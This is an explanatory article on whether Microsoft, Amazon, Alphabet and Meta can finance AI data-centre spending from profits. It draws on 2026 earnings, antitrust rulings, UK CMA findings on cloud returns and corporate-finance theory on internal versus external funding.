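# Can the dominant cloud and platform companies pay for AI data centres out of their profits?

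## What does it mean to pay for data centres out of profits?

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the parent of Facebook and Instagram) are hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on the largest scale. Some analysts add Oracle or SpaceX to the group. The first four made their fortunes before the present AI boom, in search and social advertising, business software, online retail and ordinary cloud services, and for years they paid for their data centres with cash from those businesses. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), found that the American firms now leading AI investment (these four and Oracle) have historically carried much less debt than other firms. Their operations were profitable enough to fund what they built.

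When a company pays for data centres with its own cash flow and savings, economists call it internal finance. External finance comes from lenders or new shareholders. The difference matters most when an investment fails, because a company that has spent its own money owes nobody for it.

### Where the money comes from

Meta is the simplest of the four. From July to September 2026, advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion revenue, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). 杨 (2026) reported in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* that the apps that carry this advertising earned an operating profit of $17.1 billion, even after a $9.9 billion legal settlement, while the virtual-reality division lost $4.1 billion.

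Alphabet also depends on advertising, but it has a large second business. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, took in $96.3 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion revenue that quarter. Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and now sells Google's own AI chips, took in $30.7 billion and earned $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Google Services made an operating profit of $39.2 billion. Other units and central costs reduced Alphabet's total operating profit to $40.6 billion.

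Amazon makes most of its operating profit from its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), but most of its sales come from its other businesses. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS made $46.0 billion of the company's $201.9 billion in sales for the quarter and $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion operating profit. The North American and international segments, which include the online shops, earned the other $10.3 billion on more than three times AWS's sales.

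Since this autumn, Microsoft has reported its office programs, server software and Azure cloud service as one segment, called Agents and Infra. The segment brought in $76.8 billion of the company's $92.3 billion revenue, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results. *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) reports that it also earned $40.6 billion of that quarter's $45.9 billion operating profit. The rest came from Windows licences for PC makers, Xbox and search advertising, where revenue fell by 3%. Because Agents and Infra combines decades-old office software with new AI services, it is impossible to tell from its profit alone how much comes from products that predate the AI boom.

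### What the money buys

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the electrical supply and cooling they need. One built for AI holds servers fitted with specialised chips, and networking equipment that lets thousands of those chips work on one task. It may also need a new grid connection or its own power station. Aldasoro and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a quarter of the cost goes on the physical structure and three quarters on the equipment inside.

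Alphabet's figures are close to that. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% went on data centres with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Most of the money therefore goes on equipment that wears out or becomes outdated sooner than the data centres.

Accountants call this spending capital expenditure, or capex, because it buys assets that last for years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' reports, put the four companies' combined capex at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Together they plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in the whole of 2026. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's share, about $220 billion, goes mostly on AI data centres but also covers robots, semiconductors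 and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results but delivers strong cloud*).

### Why profit and cash part ways

The four companies' combined operating profit for that quarter was about $128 billion, compared with the $210 billion of capex. The difference is not a loss, because profit and cash flow are different measures.

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business. When a company buys a server, it spreads the price over the years it expects to use the machine, and each year's share, called depreciation, reduces profit. A $60,000 server expected to last six years reduces profit by $10,000 a year, but the supplier usually wants the full $60,000 at or near delivery.

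Operating cash flow is the cash that a business brings in during a period, before capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex. A company can use positive free cash flow to pay its shareholders, repay debt or save, but if free cash flow is negative, it must draw on savings or find outside money.

Profit can look better or worse than the cash position, so a reader needs both figures. In Alphabet's third quarter, capex was $51.4 billion, but depreciation reduced profit by only $8.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Operating profit rose by 30%, while free cash flow was negative, mainly because of capex. Alphabet also paid for a growing stock of chip systems awaiting sale and settled a European fine. Net income, which is profit after interest, tax and investment results, fell in the same quarter, largely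 because Alphabet's shares in other companies lost $8.7 billion in value, a loss that took no cash out of the company.

The contrast is even sharper at Amazon, whose third-quarter operating margin of 13.9% was the highest in its history. Over the twelve months to September 2026, its operating cash flow grew 29% to $168.3 billion, but its free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion.

### A worked example

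A hypothetical firm has an operating cash flow of $150 billion a year and savings of $50 billion. It spends $100 billion on data centres in the first year and $180 billion in the second, while its customers pay it the same amount in both years.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 150 | 150 |
| Capital expenditure | 100 | 180 |
| Free cash flow | 50 | −30 |
| Dividends | 20 | 20 |
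| Share buybacks | 20 | 0 |
| Change in savings | +10 | −30 |
| New borrowing | 0 | 20 |

In the first year the firm has enough money for everything. It pays a dividend of 20, spends another 20 to buy back its own shares (which gives each remaining share a larger claim on the profits) and saves 10. In the second year the data centres cost 30 more than the business brings in. The firm stops buybacks first, because shareholders count on them less than on a dividend. It still pays the dividend of 20, so it is 50 short. It takes 30 from savings and borrows 20.

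A third year like the second would use up the savings. In the fourth year, the firm would have to borrow the whole 50, cut the dividend or sell new shares. Each of these has drawbacks. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, but Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, pointed out that new shares would dilute existing owners' holdings and bonds would add expense and risk.

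At first, the firm's profit falls much less than its free cash flow. Suppose that its equipment lasts five years, that it had spent 100 a year for a long time, and that there are no taxes or interest. Depreciation in the first year is then 100, a fifth of each of the last five years' purchases, and profit is 50. In the second year depreciation rises to only 116, so profit falls by 16 to 34, while free cash flow falls by 80. If the new data centres had brought in 20 of extra cash that year, profit would have risen to 54 even though free cash flow would have been −10.

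But if the firm keeps spending 180 a year and the data centres bring in nothing extra, rising depreciation cuts profit by another 16 each year, to 18, then 2, then −14, and in the sixth year to −30, the same as its free cash flow. Spreading the cost delays the fall in profit by a few years, but it cannot make an unprofitable investment profitable.

Negative free cash flow does not prove failure either. 王 (2026) pointed out in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, a survey of the third-quarter results, that companies pay for data centres over a short period and recover the money over years of sales. Success depends on whether later revenue covers depreciation, running costs, interest and the next round of hardware, which the cash flow statement cannot show when the money is spent.

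### The case for rich owners

At a press conference on 29 October 2025, after a cut in interest rates, Victoria Guida of Politico questioned Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve. She asked how worried he was about the economic effects of a sudden contraction in technology investment, and whether the 1990s held any lessons. Powell answered that this boom was different because today's highly valued companies "actually have earnings", whereas those of the dot-com bubble "were ideas rather than companies". He added that consumer spending was a much bigger part of the economy than AI. The extracts in EconomicGreenfield's *Jerome Powell’s October 29, 2025 Press Conference* (2025) include the full exchange.

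Many people take this as a reason for calm about AI finance, and it is a good reason, though a limited one. A start-up that borrows to build a data centre has nothing else to repay the loan with. If there is a demand shortfall, meaning that AI revenue is too low or comes too late to cover the data centre's costs, its lenders lose money and may then lend less to others. A hyperscaler in the same position still has income from search advertising or office software. If it built the data centre with its own cash, the loss falls not on lenders but on its shareholders, who accepted that risk and still own a profitable company.

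The argument can hold even if a company borrows some of the money. The invented firm owes 20 at the end of its second year. Suppose everything it has built for AI then turns out to be worthless, and it stops building. Its old businesses still bring in 150 a year, enough to repay the debt in less than two months. On this view, large and secure profits help protect the financial system from a failed investment, so society can let rich companies make expensive mistakes.

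Powell did not go that far. The answer compared two generations of companies and did not mention their lenders, and a company that has earnings may not be using them to pay for its data centres. Earlier in the same press conference, Powell had said of the data centres, "I don't know how those investments will work out". Two Fortune articles read more into the remark about earnings. Roytburg (2025), in *Powell says that, unlike the dotcom boom, AI spending isn’t a bubble*, took Powell's view to be that corporate cash flow, more than speculative debt, was financing the boom. Ma (2025) inferred that borrowing costs mattered less because actual earnings supported the spending. Powell had said that data-centre investment was not especially sensitive to interest rates, but explained this by the companies' long-run expectations for AI.

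The companies' profits can act as a cushion only if they are secure, cover the spending on data centres, and do not depend on AI.

Secure profits are profits that rivals, courts and regulators cannot easily take away. A company has market power if it can keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing the business to rivals. Such a company can count on next year's profit more than a company in a crowded market can, but legal action can still reduce that profit. Meta's settlement with American state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health reduced its operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 by more than two fifths.

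The answer to whether profits cover the spending has changed since Powell spoke. By Fitzgerald's count, the four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latest quarter, free cash flow was negative at all of them except Microsoft.

Independence from AI is the easiest of the three to overlook. The result in the invented example depends on the 150 continuing to come in after the AI investment fails. The real companies' other profits are less separate from AI. AWS supplied about 60% of the growth in Amazon's operating profit between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who spend more on AI also buy more of the company's ordinary cloud services. Google Cloud's profit tripled over the same period on demand for AI, and the increase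 equalled about four fifths of the rise in Alphabet's total. Advertising is also partly tied to AI, since Alphabet credits AI with faster growth in searches and Meta uses it to make its advertisements more effective. If demand for AI fell short, the companies would therefore lose some of the profit that is supposed to absorb the loss.

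## How much of the hyperscalers' profit comes from market power?

Market power protects profits from rivals, but it also draws scrutiny from courts and regulators. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes direct evidence of market power, which concerns the market as it is today (for instance, whether prices rose after a merger), from indirect evidence, which concerns features of the market that favour a single seller. High profit margins are a reason to investigate, but they prove little by themselves. In the third quarter of 2026, margins in the hyperscalers' main segments ranged from 7% to 53%.

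| Segment, third quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Operating profit ($bn) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Services | 96.3 | 39.2 | 41% |
| Meta's apps | about 64 | 17.1 (27.0 before a legal settlement) | 27% (42%) |
| Microsoft's Agents and Infra | 76.8 | 40.6 | 53% |
| Amazon outside AWS | 155.9 | 10.3 | 7% |
| AWS | 46.0 | 17.8 | 39% |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 11.1 | 36% |

The segments in which these companies report profit do not match the markets that courts and regulators study. Alphabet's Google Services segment, for example, combines search with YouTube, subscriptions, devices and tools for selling advertisements on other websites, and Alphabet does not publish the profit of each. A legal finding can therefore show which profits depend on market power but not how large they are.

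### Advertising at Google and Meta

Alphabet took in $198 billion from search in 2024, more than half of its revenue. In August of that year a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected monopolies in search and in the text advertisements that appear with the results. Google handled about 89% of American searches in 2020, and about 95% of those on phones. In 2021 it paid $26.3 billion, much of it to Apple, to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. Users can change the default, but few do. Microsoft's Bing, the default on the company's Edge browser, handled about 80% of searches on Edge, compared with about 6% across the whole market.

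Mehta also had direct evidence of Google's market power. Google set the prices of text advertisements without considering what its rivals charged. It also concluded from a study it ran in 2020 that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. A company with strong competitors would risk losing revenue by doing either.

In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but let it keep paying for default placement. Both sides appealed. The enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states in the case argue that Google will otherwise remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults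 with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google argues that it won customers by competing on the merits, which "never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Google and the Justice Department jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The monopoly finding still stands, but the appeals court could overturn it.

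Google lost a separate case over advertising technology, the software that sells and places advertisements on other companies' websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two parts of this business, the servers that publishers use to manage their advertising space and the exchange where they auction it. Google had about 90% of the server market. Publishers stayed with its server partly because Google tied it to its exchange, which had the most advertisers. The exchange kept about 20% of each sale for more than a decade, although rivals charged less.

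In September 2026 Judge Brinkema declined to break up Google's ad tech business and instead ordered a long list of changes in its conduct (Law360, *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*). The Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). Much less money is at stake than in the search case. Google sold about $30 billion of advertising on other companies' sites and apps in 2024, and it passes most of that to the publishers.

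Without its legal settlement, Meta would have had a slightly higher margin than Google Services, yet the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) failed to prove that Meta has a monopoly. The FTC argued that Meta had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to remove competitors, and that it dominated a market for keeping up with friends and family, with Snapchat as its main rival. Judge James Boasberg rejected that market definition in November 2025. People now spend most of their time on Facebook and Instagram watching material from strangers, much as they do on TikTok and YouTube. When one of these services was unavailable, many of its users switched to the others. Boasberg found that adding TikTok alone to the market was enough to defeat the FTC's case. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

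Meta's users stay largely because other people do, but this network effect has not kept all of them. In surveys cited in Barnett's *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), the share of American teenagers who used Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. Over the same period, the share who used Instagram, which Meta also owns, rose from 52% to 62%, so Meta kept many of the people that Facebook lost.

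The ruling concerned competition for users, who pay nothing. Meta's profit comes from advertisers, and the FTC did not ask the court to decide whether advertisers have good alternatives. Even if users can switch easily from Instagram to TikTok, a small shop may find no other advertising that reaches its customers as cheaply. The FTC's loss therefore weakens the case that Meta's profits come from market power, but does not rule it out.

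### Microsoft's software and Amazon's marketplace

Most of the recent evidence on Microsoft comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026) estimates that more than 20 million people in the UK rely on Microsoft's business software every working day. The investigation covers Office and its Copilot assistants, Windows for PCs and servers, databases and security software. The law firm Macfarlanes reported in *Getting down to business* that the CMA had initial evidence of Microsoft market shares above 70%.

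Organisations often buy these products together, and it is hard to change supplier for just one because the replacement has to work with all the others. An earlier CMA inquiry, into cloud computing, found that customers were unable or unwilling to leave several of the products. Its *Summary of final decision* (2025) also contains direct evidence of market power. Amazon and Google must buy licences from Microsoft if their cloud customers want to run Microsoft software. For some products, Microsoft can charge Amazon and Google more for the licence than it charges some of its own cloud customers for the finished service, which is possible only if its rivals cannot do without the product.

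On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", a legal designation for companies with substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity. It found that Microsoft had strong positions in all five areas, according to The News International's *UK regulator targets Microsoft’s business software over competition concerns* (2026). Salvador's *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (2026) reports that more than a million British businesses and public bodies use the products covered by the proposal. A designation would let the CMA set rules for Microsoft's conduct, but it would not mean that Microsoft had broken the law. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the consultation page for its *Proposed decision* (2026).

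Microsoft (2026) told the CMA that it operates in a "vigorously competitive environment". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, agreed in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), arguing that Google's rival office software is gaining share and that Copilot has many competitors. Barnett cites a 2022 survey that put Office at 48% of the world market for office software and Google at 46%. The survey counted users, many of whom pay nothing for Google's version. Microsoft's profits come from organisations that pay for the whole set of products, so similar user numbers are weak evidence that those organisations could easily leave.

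Amazon is different because its businesses outside AWS keep only about 7% of their revenue as operating profit. The research firm eMarketer has put Amazon's share of American online retail at roughly 40%. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that it punishes sellers who offer lower prices on other sites and in effect makes them buy its delivery service to qualify for Prime, its subscription scheme. The FTC says fees and advertising take close to half of a typical seller's revenue. Sellers stay because the shoppers are there, and Prime members have a reason to return because they have already paid for delivery.

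No court has yet ruled on these claims. The court had scheduled the trial for February 2027, and it had not begun when Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* appeared in September 2026. According to Law360, American agencies had by then failed in all three of their attempts to break up a large technology company.

The low margin does not rule out market power, because it is an average across several businesses. Amazon earns little on each item it sells itself, but it also had revenue of $156 billion from seller services and $56 billion from advertising in 2024. It does not publish a profit for either. Amazon could charge high fees and still have a low average margin if it spends the proceeds on low prices and fast delivery. Even then, the money left over for data centres is small for a business of this size.

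### Cloud computing

The CMA found in its *Summary of final decision* that Microsoft and AWS each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic computing infrastructure, such as processing power and storage, across the UK and the European Economic Area combined in 2024, while Google had 5% to 10%. Microsoft and AWS had smaller shares of the market for tools to build and run applications, at 20% to 30% and 10% to 20% respectively.

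Fewer than 1% of customers change provider each year. Providers may charge "egress fees" for transferring data to another cloud. The technical work of switching can cost more than these fees, because each provider designs its services differently and a company may have to rewrite its programs and retrain its staff. Larger customers often use two or more clouds, but they usually spend most of their cloud budget with one. New competitors need to spend heavily on data centres before they have customers, and they cannot recover most of that money if they fail.

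The inquiry group concluded that AWS and Microsoft each have significant market power and that competition is not working well. It calculated, as an illustration, that prices 5% above those in a well-functioning market would cost British customers about £500 million a year, but it did not estimate how much customers overpay.

The group recommended that the CMA consider both companies for strategic market status in cloud computing. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps on egress fees and on making services work together, according to a CMA press release. Another Macfarlanes article, *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, pointed out that the group could have imposed remedies itself. By October the CMA thought the companies could do more, and in November it began collecting evidence from developers, according to the timeline in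 its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

From 12 January 2027, the European Union's Data Act bars cloud providers from charging customers to switch providers. In November 2025 the European Commission also opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should face the stricter rules of the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish them within about a year.

### Separating rent from a normal return

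Some profit is necessary. Investors will not build a data centre unless they expect to earn at least what they could get elsewhere for the same risk, and economists call this minimum the cost of capital. A profit that only matches it is a normal return, and anything above it is rent. The calculation needs three numbers:

*rent = (return on capital − cost of capital) × capital employed*

The return on capital is operating profit divided by capital employed, which is the value of the buildings, servers and other assets the business uses, minus what it owes suppliers and customers in the ordinary course of trade. The CMA made this comparison for the cloud businesses in *Appendix E* of its decision.

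The CMA estimated the cost of capital with a standard model, which adds a premium for the risk of shares to the return on safe government bonds. At the low end, the safe return was 0.2% a year after inflation and the premium was 6.0%. The companies' shares moved about as much as the market, so investors needed a return of 6.2%, or 8.3% with inflation of 2%. To provide that after paying tax at 15%, the companies had to earn 9.8%. At the high end, the figure was 13.9%, and the CMA used a range of 10% to 14%.

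AWS made an operating profit of $40 billion in 2024. One of the CMA's calculations put its return on capital at 30%, which implies capital of about $133 billion. At a cost of capital of 12%, the middle of the range, investors required a return of $16 billion. The remaining $24 billion, or 60% of the profit, was rent.

The CMA also calculated a deliberately cautious return of 26%, which ignored what AWS owed. Combining both returns with both ends of the cost-of-capital range gives a rent of $18 billion to $27 billion. On these figures, just under half to two thirds of AWS's 2024 profit was more than investors needed.

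One good year would be weak evidence of market power, because high returns should attract competitors who bring prices down. But AWS's return has exceeded 20% every year since 2016. Azure's did so in each of the latest three years that the CMA studied, up to mid-2024. The larger Microsoft unit that contains Azure, server software and databases had a return above 45% every year from 2018 to 2024.

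### What the accounts leave out

Many of the companies' most valuable assets are intangible, such as software, know-how and reputation. Accountants usually treat the money spent on creating these assets as a running cost, so the assets don't appear as capital. If AWS had $50 billion of such assets missing from its accounts, counting them would raise its capital to $183 billion and reduce its rent, on the middle assumptions, from $24 billion to $18 billion. AWS argued that the CMA should count its brand, its intellectual property and its goodwill, which is the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of its identifiable assets.

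The CMA agreed to count an intangible asset only if a company could identify it separately and had paid for it to obtain future earnings, over and above the costs of running the business. It said AWS had not shown this for any of the assets in question. There is good reason to be strict about goodwill, because its value can include expected monopoly profits. If a monopoly has $100 of equipment and earns $30 a year, investors who want a 10% return would pay $300 for it. Counting that whole price as capital lowers the measured return from 30% to 10%, so the rent disappears from the calculation even though customers still pay the same prices.

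Assets missing from the accounts would have to be very large to explain AWS's returns. At a 12% cost of capital, a $40 billion profit is a normal return on $333 billion, which is $200 billion more than the capital in the example. Missing assets are a more plausible explanation for the returns on Microsoft's older software, which needs few buildings and servers. Part of its return of more than 45% may reflect decades of programming that no longer appears in the accounts.

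Shared costs also complicate the estimates. Microsoft told the CMA that it does not calculate Azure's operating profit or prepare a balance sheet for it. The CMA therefore assigned Azure a share of the larger unit's selling, research and administrative costs in proportion to its revenue. The figure for Azure's assets also included some that Azure does not use exclusively, which would make its return look too low. The estimate for AWS is more reliable because AWS publishes its own accounts. However, Amazon still decides how to divide some costs between AWS and the rest of the company. If another $5 billion of those costs belonged to AWS, its rent in the example would fall to $19 billion.

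Microsoft objected that assuming longer lives for servers had raised profits without any change in the business. The CMA replied in *Appendix E* that a longer life also keeps more of a server's value in the accounts as capital, so the higher profit and higher capital largely offset each other in the return on capital. Microsoft also wanted the CMA to include the full historical cost of building Azure. The CMA refused because equipment that had worn out before 2018 had earned returns in earlier years, and the calculation left those returns out too.

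The estimates stop at 2024, apart from some figures for early 2025, and the companies have since added a great deal of capital. Microsoft's AI services earned lower gross margins than the rest of Azure, and the CMA expected that Microsoft's cloud returns would have been higher without them. A data centre that earns exactly its cost of capital adds to profit without adding rent, so AWS's larger profit in 2026 does not show that its rent has grown in proportion.

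### Other explanations for high profits

Even a reliable estimate of rent does not show where the rent comes from. A company may earn more than its rivals because it has lower costs or a better product. The CMA found that larger cloud providers have lower average costs, so they can earn more than smaller competitors at the same prices. Customers may benefit from these lower costs, even though they make it harder for new providers to enter the market.

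High returns can also compensate investors for earlier risks. Google Cloud lost 74 cents for every dollar of revenue in 2018 and did not make an annual profit until 2023. Looking only at the profitable years, or only at the companies that succeeded, overstates the returns investors expected when they put in the money. This argument is stronger for Google than for AWS, which by 2024 had earned more than its cost of capital for ten years.

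Google Cloud also shows that margins are a poor measure of dominance. Its margin of 36% in the third quarter of 2026 was close to that of AWS, although its share of the European infrastructure market was no more than 10% in 2024. Demand for AI computing is a likelier explanation than captive customers. When every provider has more customers than it can serve, even a smaller one can charge high prices, but those profits may last only until enough new data centres open. *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*, from the law firm Steptoe, makes the related point that cloud computing has several large suppliers and no monopolist.

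Barnett disputes the claim that digital companies hold entrenched monopolies. Nokia and BlackBerry once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones, but the iPhone and Android soon displaced them. Digital companies have also lowered many prices, some to zero, while expanding what customers can buy. Both points are true, but the fact that users get search and social networks for free is not evidence about what advertisers pay. Goldstein and Salib defend some market power because the prospect of temporary monopoly profits encourages companies to invent, which is why patents exist. Their argument is about AI models, and it would apply to search or office software only if today's profits still reward companies more for improving their products than for holding a contract or being the default setting.

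AI may already be weakening Google's position. Barnett cites a report that Apple executives attributed a fall in Safari searches to AI tools such as ChatGPT. Mehta also cited the arrival of such tools as a reason for milder remedies. So far Alphabet's results show little sign of the threat, since searches are growing faster than before. But if people ask chatbots the questions that advertisers pay most to appear beside, a monopoly finding based on evidence from 2020 and 2021 will be of little use for predicting profits in 2030.

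### The best and weakest evidence

The evidence that profit comes from market power is strongest for Google search. After a full trial, a judge found that Google had a very high market share and had acted in ways that would have lost it business if it had faced strong competitors, although the appeal is still undecided. The finding on Google's advertising technology is also clear, but it concerns far less profit.

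The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) measured the returns of AWS and Microsoft's cloud business over several years and found barriers that explain why competition had not reduced them. It found that both companies were strong, but that neither had a monopoly. Its conclusions about competition apply to British markets, although its profit figures are global. In Microsoft's other business software, high market shares and the prices rivals pay for licences also suggest market power, but the CMA has not made its final decision.

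Meta is very profitable, but it has won its case so far, and that case has not tested whether its advertisers have alternatives. The evidence of large monopoly profits is weakest for Amazon's marketplace, because the FTC's claims have not reached trial and the business reports a thin margin.

The evidence of market power is stronger for Google Services, AWS, and Microsoft's Agents and Infra, which together earned about $98 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The four companies' total operating profit, after central costs and losses elsewhere, was about $128 billion. The $98 billion includes normal returns and the profits of more competitive products, so it is not an estimate of rent. The published returns allow a reasonable estimate of rent only for AWS, where it was roughly half to two thirds of the profit in 2024.

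## Why would a dominant company find it easier to finance investment itself?

Market power gives a company larger and safer profits, but those profits help it build data centres only if its own money is cheaper or easier to use than outside money. In 1958 the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller described conditions under which a company's own money has no such advantage: there are no taxes or fees, and investors know as much about a company's projects as its managers do. A company that lacks the cash for a good project can then sell shares or bonds at a fair price, and one with no good use for its cash can pay it to shareholders, who invest it elsewhere. Under these conditions, Google's profits from search advertising would give it no advantage in financing AI over a start-up with equally good plans.

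Real capital markets differ from this benchmark in several ways. Companies pay fees and expenses to sell securities. In the early 1970s, these took about 14% of the proceeds of American share issues under $1 million and 4% of those above $100 million, according to figures cited in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, 1988). For many years, American tax rates also favoured companies that kept their profits over those that paid dividends. A company of Microsoft's size could bear these costs. The larger problem is that outside investors know less about a company than its managers do.

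### What outside investors do not know

Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have*, showed that a company may give up a good project because it would have to sell shares to pay for it. In an invented example, a company with no cash needs $100 million for a project that will be worth $110 million. Its managers know whether its existing business is worth $150 million or $50 million, but investors know only that the two are equally likely.

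If investors expected both kinds of company to sell shares, they would value the company and its project at $210 million on average and ask for 48% of it in return for their $100 million. But the stronger company would be worth $260 million with the project. Its original owners would keep 52% of that, or $136 million, which is less than the $150 million they would have if the company did nothing. So the stronger company does not sell shares, and it loses a project that would have added $10 million to its value.

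Investors can work this out too. They conclude that any company selling shares is probably the weaker one, so its share price falls when it announces the sale. *Stock Issues and Investment Policy When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (Myers and Majluf, 1982), an earlier version of the theory, concluded that spare cash is valuable if it makes a share sale less likely. With $100 million in the bank, the stronger company would have built the project and kept the whole gain.

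Borrowing causes less trouble because a lender receives a fixed sum. Even the weaker company would be worth $160 million with its project, enough to repay a $100 million loan, so a lender has little need to know which company is borrowing. Companies therefore follow a "pecking order", using their own cash first, then borrowing, and selling new shares last.

Debt becomes more expensive as a company borrows more, because a heavily indebted company may miss a payment and its managers may be tempted by risky projects whose losses would fall mainly on the lenders. Lenders protect themselves with conditions, called covenants, that can limit further borrowing, dividends or capital spending. Fazzari and colleagues point out that a fall in a company's cash flow makes new debt more expensive, probably just when the company needs it most.

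### How the cost gap decides what gets built

Suppose a $10 billion data centre would return 9% a year, or $900 million. A company's own cash also has a cost of capital, perhaps 8%, so a company that financed the data centre itself would be left with $100 million a year. A company that had to pay outside investors 11% would lose $200 million a year on the same building, so it would not build it, even though the data centre would be just as useful to it. A company with some cash would break even if it supplied two thirds of the money itself at 8% and raised the rest at 11%.

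A bad project is still bad when a company pays for it with its own money. If the data centre returned only 7%, neither company should build it, though managers with a lot of spare cash may be tempted to.

Market power lets a company build more before it needs outside money. It also makes the company's profits more dependable, which reassures lenders and makes outside money cheaper. For a hyperscaler, the gap between the cost of outside and internal money may be much narrower than three percentage points, since Fazzari and colleagues thought that the source of finance might make little difference to mature companies with well-known prospects. But investors know much less about how AI will make money than they do about search advertising and office software, so the gap may be wider for AI projects than for the companies' older businesses.

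### Does investment follow cash?

If raising outside money costs a company more than using its own profits, its investment should rise and fall with its cash flow. Fazzari and colleagues tested this on 422 growing American manufacturers between 1970 and 1984. They expected the effect to be largest at companies that paid almost no dividends, because a company that keeps nearly all its profit probably has no other cheap source of money. Forty-nine of the companies paid out less than 10% of their income as dividends in at least ten of the fifteen years. The researchers compared these with 334 that generally paid out more than 20%, and put the other 39 in a middle group.

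A company may invest more in a good year simply because its prospects have improved, so the researchers controlled for Tobin's q. This is the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets, and it should rise when investors see better opportunities. An extra dollar of cash flow went with 46 cents of extra investment at the low-dividend companies and 23 cents at the high-dividend ones. From 1970 to 1975, when investors knew less about the low-dividend companies, the figures were 67 and 25 cents.

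In *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, Kaplan and Zingales (1997) read the annual reports of the same 49 companies and concluded that the companies could have invested more in 85% of the years studied. Hewlett-Packard, one of the 49, wrote in its 1982 annual report that it paid for most things out of its operations, and that "this self-financing concept has not been a constraint on the company's growth". The link between cash flow and investment was strongest at the companies with the easiest access to money. It was twice as strong at companies whose profits comfortably covered interest payments in every year as at the rest.

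This looks odd, but Kaplan and Zingales showed that it is consistent with the theory. A company invests until the return on another dollar of investment equals the cost of another dollar from outside. In a simplified form of their model, one more dollar of internal cash changes investment by:

*extra investment = c ÷ (b + c)*

Here *c* is how fast the cost of outside money rises as the company raises more, and *b* is how fast the return falls as it invests more. If outside money costs the same however much the company raises, *c* is zero and extra cash doesn't change investment, as in Modigliani and Miller's benchmark. Suppose *c* is 1 for two companies. The first is short of cash and has a few vital projects, after which returns fall quickly, so *b* is 3. An extra dollar of cash raises its investment by 25 cents and replaces 75 cents of outside money. The second has more cash and many projects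 of similar quality, so *b* is 1 and an extra dollar raises its investment by 50 cents. The richer company's investment therefore responds more to extra cash, even though it has less trouble raising money.

The same two economists later gave Microsoft as an example. Its investment followed its cash flow closely between 1986 and 1997, yet it had no debt and held almost $9 billion in cash by the end of that period. A hyperscaler may likewise keep its spending within its cash flow because its managers prefer to use the company's own money, rather than because lenders would refuse it more.

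### When one business pays for another

Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein stressed that headquarters distribute capital among a company's own businesses, which economists call an internal capital market. Most research on finance instead concerns money from outside the company. An internal capital market lets Google use money from search to build data centres without first persuading a bank or a new shareholder, but it also makes the data centres depend on how well search does.

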